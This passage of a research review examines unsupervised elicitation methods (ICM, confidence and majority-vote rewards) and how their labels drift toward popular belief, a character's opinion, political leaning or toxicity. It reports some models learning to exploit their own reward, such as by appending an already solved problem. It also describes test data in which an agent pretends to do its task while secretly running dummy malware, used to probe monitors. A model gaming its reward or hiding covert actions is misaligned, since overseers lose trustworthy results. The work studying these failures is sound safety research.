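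The least secure claim is that mutual predictability is the main cause of ICM's success. Testing it would require running ICM and bootstrapping on the same examples, with the same corrected prompt and a TruthfulQA rule that does not use the golden labels. Including tasks on which random labels and simple consistency do badly would also help, because on Alpaca a better method has hardly any room to improve on these baselines.

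## Can self-made labels improve what the model writes?

The labels in the previous section taught models to judge text, but most people want a model to write it. To use a model's judgment to improve its writing, researchers usually have the model label which of two outputs is better, then train a reward model on those labels to score individual outputs. A copy of the model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

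In one common version, called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's score counts only relative to the others:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. A penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much from its starting version.

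### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues tried this with Claude 4 Sonnet, using the fine-tuning version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of outputs by which output was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on a mix of mathematics, coding and instruction following. The training data was not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining corpus, so memorised labels cannot explain the result.

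The two assistants scored about the same on average when answering RewardBench prompts. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality. It also learned faster, and on the two chat parts of the benchmark it learned 2.5 times as fast.

However, the scores came from another reward model, Anthropic's production one for Claude 4 Opus, and may not match how people would rate the assistants. It is unclear which assistant this favours. If Anthropic trained this reward model on similar human labels, it would favour the assistant trained on human labels. But if Claude models share some quirk in what they rate highly, the other assistant could have learned to exploit it.

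Wen and colleagues also trained only these two assistants. A third, trained on zero-shot labels with the contradictions repaired, would have been a useful comparison, since such labels worked nearly as well as golden ones on Alpaca. Without it, we cannot tell whether the rest of ICM was necessary for the assistant.

The ICM reward model was the less accurate of the two, but it produced an equally good assistant. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that models that score each step of a solution were useful even though they did not locate wrong steps perfectly. A reward model only has to rank the outputs its assistant writes, and a benchmark of other models' outputs may not measure this ability well.

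Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the procedure on moral judgements. They used ICM to label 4,000 examples, trained a Mistral-based reward model on those to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model judged 71.3–75.4% of new cases correctly, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. They then used both reward models for reinforcement learning, but these percentages don't measure what the resulting models write.

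### Confidence as the reward

For reasoning tasks, some researchers do without a reward model. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for being confident. At each position in an answer, they measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal. With a vocabulary of V tokens, where token *j* has probability pⱼ, this is

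certainty = −(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V × pⱼ)

The reward is the average certainty over the whole answer. If the model had only two tokens to choose from, the certainty would be 0 at even odds, 0.51 at 90% to 10%, and 1.61 at 99% to 1%.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table compares the percentage accuracy from this reward with that from two others, one for matching the correct answer and one for matching the most common answer among the model's own attempts. The last two columns test programming, which was not part of the training.

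| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on the model's confidence worked nearly as well as training on correct answers for mathematics, and better for code. But the model probably learned little mathematics. After ten updates, which covered at most 1,280 problems, the model trained on confidence already scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly higher than at the end of training. It seems more likely that the model learned how to respond to the prompt. This is clearer with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, but reached 71% afterward.

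Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring confidence with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to raise its reward by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current version of the model did the scoring. A separate reward model usually stays fixed during training, so it carries the same risk.

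### The majority answer as the reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had models answer each question 64 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. They trained on the test questions, without the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while the other five models in the main comparison gained one to five points.

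Here too, some of the improvement has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5B version of the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so mathematics was probably not the main obstacle. Training on the easiest problems raised its accuracy on them to 71.2% and cut the average answer from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original ones may have been cut off before they were finished. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

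More surprisingly, models can become more accurate than the majority votes they started from. On MATH-500, the most common of 64 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for 66.4% of the problems. The model reached 83.4% after training, which suggests that it learned more than to give that answer every time.

Part of Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. On AIME 2024, the most common answer was initially right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers varied so much that most of them did not match the most common answer even when it was wrong, so they correctly received no reward.

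This is less impressive than it sounds. The model was right only about 13% of the time, so giving no rewards would have been correct about 87% of the time. Whenever the vote is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update adds up the changes from a batch of questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. In their measurements, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. So a wrong vote does little harm unless the wrong votes on other questions push in the same direction. The sum of 100 changes of equal size is about 10 times as large as one of them if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 times as large if they all point the same way.

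Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to one another as those from random rewards, while the changes from correct answers shared a direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions, but the update still made the right answer more likely for 82% of them. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct rewards did not change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a common rule based on answer length did. The match between votes and correct answers holds for single updates, but over a full run, training on correct answers gave better results.

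The model can even write the questions. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct writes problems and another solves them. The first copy gets a reward only when some but not all of the second's answers agree, which discourages problems that are too easy or too hard. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. But rewarding only the correct format raised accuracy on linear equations to 55%, which is most of the gain. For programming, where running a test is easier than writing a solution, the first copy also wrote the tests, and accuracy rose from 32% to 39%.

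### When training collapses

These gains may not last. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one. Later, the model's answers increasingly agreed with each other while its accuracy fell.

He and colleagues tested five rewards of this kind under many settings, and nearly all of them eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Training stayed stable longest when the reward was based on the majority answer or on Zhao and colleagues' measure of confidence. Zhao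 and colleagues saw no collapse when they kept the scorer up to date, but one pass through their data takes only about 59 updates, so their runs may have been too short to show one.

Training with 128 problems or fewer was stable over 600 updates, but training with 512 or more consistently went wrong. This may be why Zuo and colleagues succeeded with small test sets.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for how models collapse when trained on their own labels. Some parameters affect the answer to only one problem, while others create a shared bias that pushes all answers the same way, for example towards a particular number. Each problem's own parameters get only its share of the training, but every problem contributes to the shared bias. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the shared bias has more time to grow.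 In Ding's simplest model, with two possible answers and three votes, the bias can grow only while the leading answer has a probability below about 79%. Models that started above that level did not collapse in the simulations.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, the theory's predictions of which runs would collapse were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. The mechanism fits Wilson and colleagues' results, since wrong votes cancel only if they do not share a direction.

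A reward based on judging may last longer if answers are easy to check. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions and judged whether they were correct, and its verdicts were the reward. Around the 200th update, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judging, but they recovered and the model kept improving. It did much better than with a reward for low uncertainty, even though the training set had 4,000 problems. The post-trained Qwen3-1.7B went from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two judging prompts, so this method too depends on making the task clear.

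### Gains that fade over repeated rounds

Even without a collapse, a model can run out of mistakes it can catch. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 base models solve GSM8K problems, judge their own solutions in writing, train on the ones they accepted, and repeat the process. The gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for the 72B model as for the 7B model. When the 7B model instead judged solutions by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gain was nearly gone after one round.

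The answers also became less varied. With a few attempts per problem, the models solved more problems than before, but with many attempts they solved fewer. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge rejects rare correct answers, so training makes them even rarer. On problems where correct answers are rare, the model may settle on a wrong answer that later rounds cannot fix.

In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved more than filtering could explain, because training also taught them the required answer format.

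### Sharpening, and answers the model never gives

Huang and colleagues' theory of sharpening helps explain both the gains and the limits. It covers any training that shifts probability towards answers the model itself scores highly, whether the score is a verdict, a measure of confidence or the probability of the answer. In the last case, if β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is

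new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 0.5, training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, which gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Once one complete answer has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always produces it.

Training a model on its own labels helps if its leading answer is right and hurts if that answer is wrong. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its initial answer.

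Taking more votes does not solve this. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by taking too few samples from errors that remain however many samples are taken. If a model gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues conclude that the errors that remain generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, so their method addresses only those caused by too few samples.

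An answer that the model never gives is harder still to reach, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

average over questions of 1 / (probability of the best answer)

An answer with a probability of one in a million may therefore take about a million samples to find. "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 attempts, so its high P(True) would have had no effect on training with that many samples. The hardest cases to use are those where the model's ability to judge an answer most exceeds its ability to produce it.

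Huang and colleagues also prove that a method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this problem, but only under assumptions about the model's structure. Training on other questions can help too. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the majority answer to problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right about three times as often as chance variation between samples would produce. In a study by He and colleagues, training a model on 32 problems improved its scores on two competition benchmarks, even though nearly all the majority answers to those problems were wrong.

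These improvements were in mathematics, where the same skills and answer format serve many problems. Similar improvements are less likely for isolated facts, since practice on other questions will not teach the model which company makes the Volvo B58. For facts like that, it may work better to supply candidate answers from outside, have the model judge them, and train it on the ones it accepts. But someone would have to find candidates that include the right answer.

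## When do the labels follow something other than the truth?

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) and similar methods look for labels that fit together. Correct labels fit together, but so can labels that follow some other feature of the data, such as what most people believe or which political side a statement comes from. A model trained on such labels would learn to judge by that feature instead of by the truth.

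### Why coherent labels need not be true

Suppose a dataset contains 100 claims and popular opinion is wrong about ten of them. Labelling every claim by popular opinion creates no contradictions, as long as people don't believe both a claim and its opposite. The popular labels may even be the easier ones to predict. Say the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95 when it sees the others. Say it gives the correct labels the same probability on the 90 claims that people get right, but only 0.6 on the other ten. With these invented numbers, mutual predictability is

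popular labels: 100 × ln 0.95 ≈ −5.1

correct labels: 90 × ln 0.95 + 10 × ln 0.6 ≈ −9.7

so the popular labels win.

This doesn't always happen. ICM's labels worked well on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, even allowing for the rule that leaked some of the answers. But people have already debunked those misconceptions, often in text that the model has read. Errors that everyone still makes would be a harder test, but nobody can build a benchmark from them because nobody has identified them yet.

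In opinion experiments by Mahbub and colleagues, a model with ICM's labels for American Democrats, Republicans or Independents in its prompt predicted each group's majority opinion on new questions with 81.9% accuracy on average, compared with 81.0% for golden labels. Where Democrats and Republicans disagree, the same search for coherent labels can therefore produce good labels for either side, depending on which group the prompt names. A model that accepts both outdated facts and their updates could likewise support coherent labels that match the outdated facts.

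Qiu and colleagues argue that truth still has an advantage, because a falsehood that looks plausible alone may fit badly with everything around it. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, and also solutions that were wrong but convincing. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. They then measured how much the solutions in a group supported each other:

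support = log P(all solutions together) − sum of log P(each solution alone)

On this measure the honest solutions scored higher, even though the mathematics was far beyond the small model.

The experiment is not enough to support Qiu and colleagues' claim that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. GPT-5 made up its errors on request, so each solution could be wrong in its own way, and unrelated errors don't support each other as errors from a shared misconception would. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not detect deception that arises naturally.

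### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The golden label always marked that poem as better, as if the labeler happened to like poems about the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than guessing.

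ICM's poor performance here is what we would hope for, since nothing in the prompt pointed to the sun. If it had done well, that would most likely have been because the golden labels had leaked into the data.

Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning those it readily identifies as what is being labelled. Llama 70B can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but nothing indicated that the word was connected with quality. One extra sentence in the prompt would probably have been enough to make that connection.

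An accuracy of 50% can also come from labels that follow the model's own idea of a good poem quite consistently, since labels for the wrong concept can score the same as random ones.

### A character's opinion

In the poem test, the prompt left out the concept the researchers wanted. It would be more worrying if the labels followed something else even when the prompt included the concept. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that this can happen with probes trained using Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which rewards a probe for giving confident, opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation.

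Their argument starts with a short proof. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. A probe for whether the number of letters is even therefore does as well on this loss as a perfect probe for truth. Burns and colleagues had motivated CCS with the idea that few features besides truth would be this consistent.

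The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can only read features that the model's activations represent linearly. Which of these features it finds depends on how prominent they are, so Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS when something other than the answer was prominent.

They gave Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. With a plain prompt, probes trained with CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. Then they added a character called Alice to the prompt, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the prompt said that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and no longer predicted whether the review was positive. A probe trained on correct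 labels still worked, so the model's activations did contain the information.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have tracked something other than Alice's opinion. Each text used "positive" or "negative" twice, once for Alice's view and once for the proposed answer, so a probe could have detected only whether the two words matched. It could also have tracked which ending was more likely, since the prompt said that everyone copies Alice.

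Another of their experiments partly rules out matching words as the explanation. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She disliked capitalism, so she gave wrong answers when the topic was a company, but she sorted the other texts correctly. The prompt didn't give her opinion on the text being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies. The other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic. This makes it more plausible that those CCS probes found a feature for Alice's view, although they would give the same results if they tracked a likely continuation of the prompt.

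Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. Predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Collin Burns had suggested that there might be few features that are consistent in this way, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are too many for this to work.

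Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability addresses this objection. Unlike CCS, it draws on the normal use of the words "True" and "False". But a model can also learn from the examples in its prompt that "True" means "Alice agrees", and labels that follow Alice would then be very easy to predict. Wen and colleagues did not repeat the Alice experiment with ICM.

### A professor's answer, political leaning and toxicity

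Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Their author list overlaps with that of the study that found simple methods to be nearly as good as ICM. They used one of those simple methods, bootstrapping, as a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute. They also tested zero-shot prompts, prompts with random labels, CCS, and PCA, which uses the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. All of these methods prompted or probed Llama 3.1 base models, which judged without writing out any reasoning. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself or any kind of fine-tuning, which produced the strongest results in earlier sections.

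The first dataset consisted of GSM8K problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. The model had to judge the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. In one version, the prompt added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the final answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, one solution had extra exclamation marks and question marks, or was in the past or future tense.

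The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation, and within 2 with the altered tense. The professor is right only half the time. If a method that is right 80% of the time without the professor copies the professor's answer on some problems and labels the rest as accurately as before, a 10-point drop means that it copies on a third of all problems.

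Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor mattered most because agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. However, they did not measure salience separately from the drop in accuracy it is supposed to explain. A simpler difference is that a professor's answer, unlike exclamation marks, is normally good evidence, so it is reasonable to go along with the professor when the model is unsure about a sum. This does not improve the labels, because a method that treats people's opinions in the data as evidence will copy the mistaken ones too.

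In the second dataset, LIAR, the model judged political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels followed leaning, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still followed leaning more than accuracy, except with one type of probe that combined many PCA directions.

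Part of the reason may be that Llama 3.1 8B, the model used here, didn't know whether many of the statements were accurate. A statement's wording usually shows its leaning, while its accuracy can depend on an obscure figure. But the same lack of knowledge would equally affect the hard questions for which people want these methods.

The third dataset contained comments from a news site. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Bootstrapping, the exception, is also the most similar of these methods to ICM, so ICM might have done better here too, although bootstrapping did not prevent the same problem on the political statements.

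### When nearly every example is safe

Most benchmarks are balanced, but someone looking for rare dangers has mostly harmless examples and may have no harmful ones at all. Canavan and colleagues studied this situation using sequences of ten commands that GPT-4o mini had issued to a computer. In the safe sequences the model did an assigned task honestly, while in the malicious ones it pretended to do the task but also downloaded and ran dummy malware.

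They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to get above 0.75 was a probe trained instead only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

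A judge with an AUROC of 0.75 is not much use for finding rare dangers. It might flag 60% of malicious sequences and 25% of safe ones. If one sequence in a hundred is malicious, about 98% of the flagged sequences will be safe.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in a shorter account of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that performance was low even with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. They attribute this to salient features such as length. The data also contained an accidental clue that should have made the task easier. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

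A lack of negative examples can harm each method. When every sequence is safe, half of the labels in the bootstrapping prompt must be wrong if it contains equal numbers of both labels, as it did in earlier experiments. For CCS, subtracting the average activations should then also remove the difference in truth.

Yet this did not always happen. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did clearly worse than with balanced data when every training solution was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. Nobody can yet predict when an unbalanced dataset will ruin these methods.

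### Questions without a right answer

Some questions are too hard for the model, and others have no correct answer. Ideally a method would give those a score in the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements, such as answers to how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and had Llama 3.1 70B score them all for truth. If G stands for the scores on mathematics and P for those on politics, their measure is

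relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

Relative confidence is 100% if every political statement gets the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method without labels for this dataset had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two averages are equal, the political scores were therefore spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematics scores.

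The methods failed for different reasons. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, so it treated a value as a fact. CCS instead separated mathematics from politics, which lowers the measure because the averages differ. As Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, this mixture of topics is unrealistic, and more similar questions would not have allowed this shortcut.

The test also somewhat disadvantaged the prompts, because they offered the model only "True" and "False" and no way to decline. Canavan and colleagues used "indeterminate" as the label for value statements only in the worked examples for estimating the best achievable performance. Some of the overconfidence might disappear if the model had this third option, though it would still need some way of learning when to use it.

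### Combining predictors and adding easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or PCA directions, in the hope that at least some would follow the truth. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the running total on at least half of the training examples.

The second remedy adds labelled examples from a much easier task, in this case comparing numbers. A probe can be trained on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on correct labels for the easy ones at the same time. When several probes are combined, those that do well on the easy examples can also be given more weight.

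Both remedies helped sometimes, but no version was reliable across the tests. Combining PCA directions was the only approach that kept the labels from following political leaning on the fact-checked statements, but they still followed toxicity on the news comments. Cluster-Norm, an earlier proposal that sorts activations into groups and normalises each separately, brought no noticeable improvement when the prompt included a professor's answer.

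Combining probes has limits, because if most of them partly follow the same salient feature, the combination will follow it more closely than any one probe does.

Easy examples can teach a probe to ignore length or political leaning, but they cannot separate truth from what well-informed people believe. Everyone agrees on which of two numbers is larger, for example, so the truth, popular belief and a professor's opinion would all give the same labels. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post also says that training on easy data doesn't work very well in practice if the hard data is different enough.

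Work on lie detection suggests choosing the easy examples more carefully. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They tested whether eight existing probes, most of them trained with labels, still flagged the false statements. Many failed, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions.

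Three further tests showed what the probes had learned instead. In one, the question was what 7 + 6 is, and the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. A second test made the false answer the more likely continuation, and a third gave the character a private false belief. All eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

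Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple probe on elementary facts, including true answers that go against an instruction. It had the best overall results and passed all three tests. This is encouraging for using easy labelled examples, provided they break the link between truth and whatever else a probe might follow. Someone still has to think of what those other things might be. The probes were also tested on finished assistants, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would fix a base model's labels.

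*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, discussed below, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also bear on whether truth can be separated from belief. The second paper warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. But it also reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the one for truth. If so, truth and those past beliefs are separate features in the model, and suitable labels could be used to distinguish them.

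### Why nobody may notice

The researchers found all the failures above because they had correct labels to compare with. But unsupervised methods are mainly useful for tasks where nobody has correct labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method could do well on GSM8K but fail on that task without anyone noticing until something went badly wrong.

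The coherence score is a poor way to detect wrong labels, because the method maximises it. For the three countries where ICM did worst in Mahbub and colleagues' experiments, adding four human labels made the predictions more accurate but the labels less coherent. But when they compared three ways of choosing which questions to put to people, the one that led to the most coherent labels also gave the most accurate predictions in each country. So coherence is some evidence of accuracy, though a high score doesn't rule out a systematic error.

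Asking people about the lowest-confidence labels, as Mahbub and colleagues did, would also miss this kind of error. If a salient feature makes the wrong labels easy to predict, they will have some of the highest confidence.

It is also hard to know when to stop the search. Qiu and colleagues ran their own search for coherent answers on GSM8K with a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 46% and typically came about halfway through. Picking the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates the loss, but some of it was probably real. Qiu and colleagues suggest stopping once accuracy starts to fall, but as with the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw when they ran ICM, this requires a way to measure accuracy.

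Researchers can check for some distractions without knowing the right answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) builds a dataset by recording a model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then adding a user's opinion that agrees or disagrees with them. Researchers could test labels the same way. If the labels change when a professor's opinion is added to the prompt, they depend on that opinion, whether or not it is correct. This test works only for features that researchers can think of and add or remove, and they can't remove a popular belief from the text a model has already learned from.

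Changing the wording of the prompt is a similar check. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that Chinchilla's probes became more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to take questions literally. A large change is a sign that the method is fragile, but without correct labels, researchers can't tell which wording to trust.

Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as intended. Where people cannot judge the answers, they would have to check this on easier cases and hope that the model applies the same concept to the hard ones.
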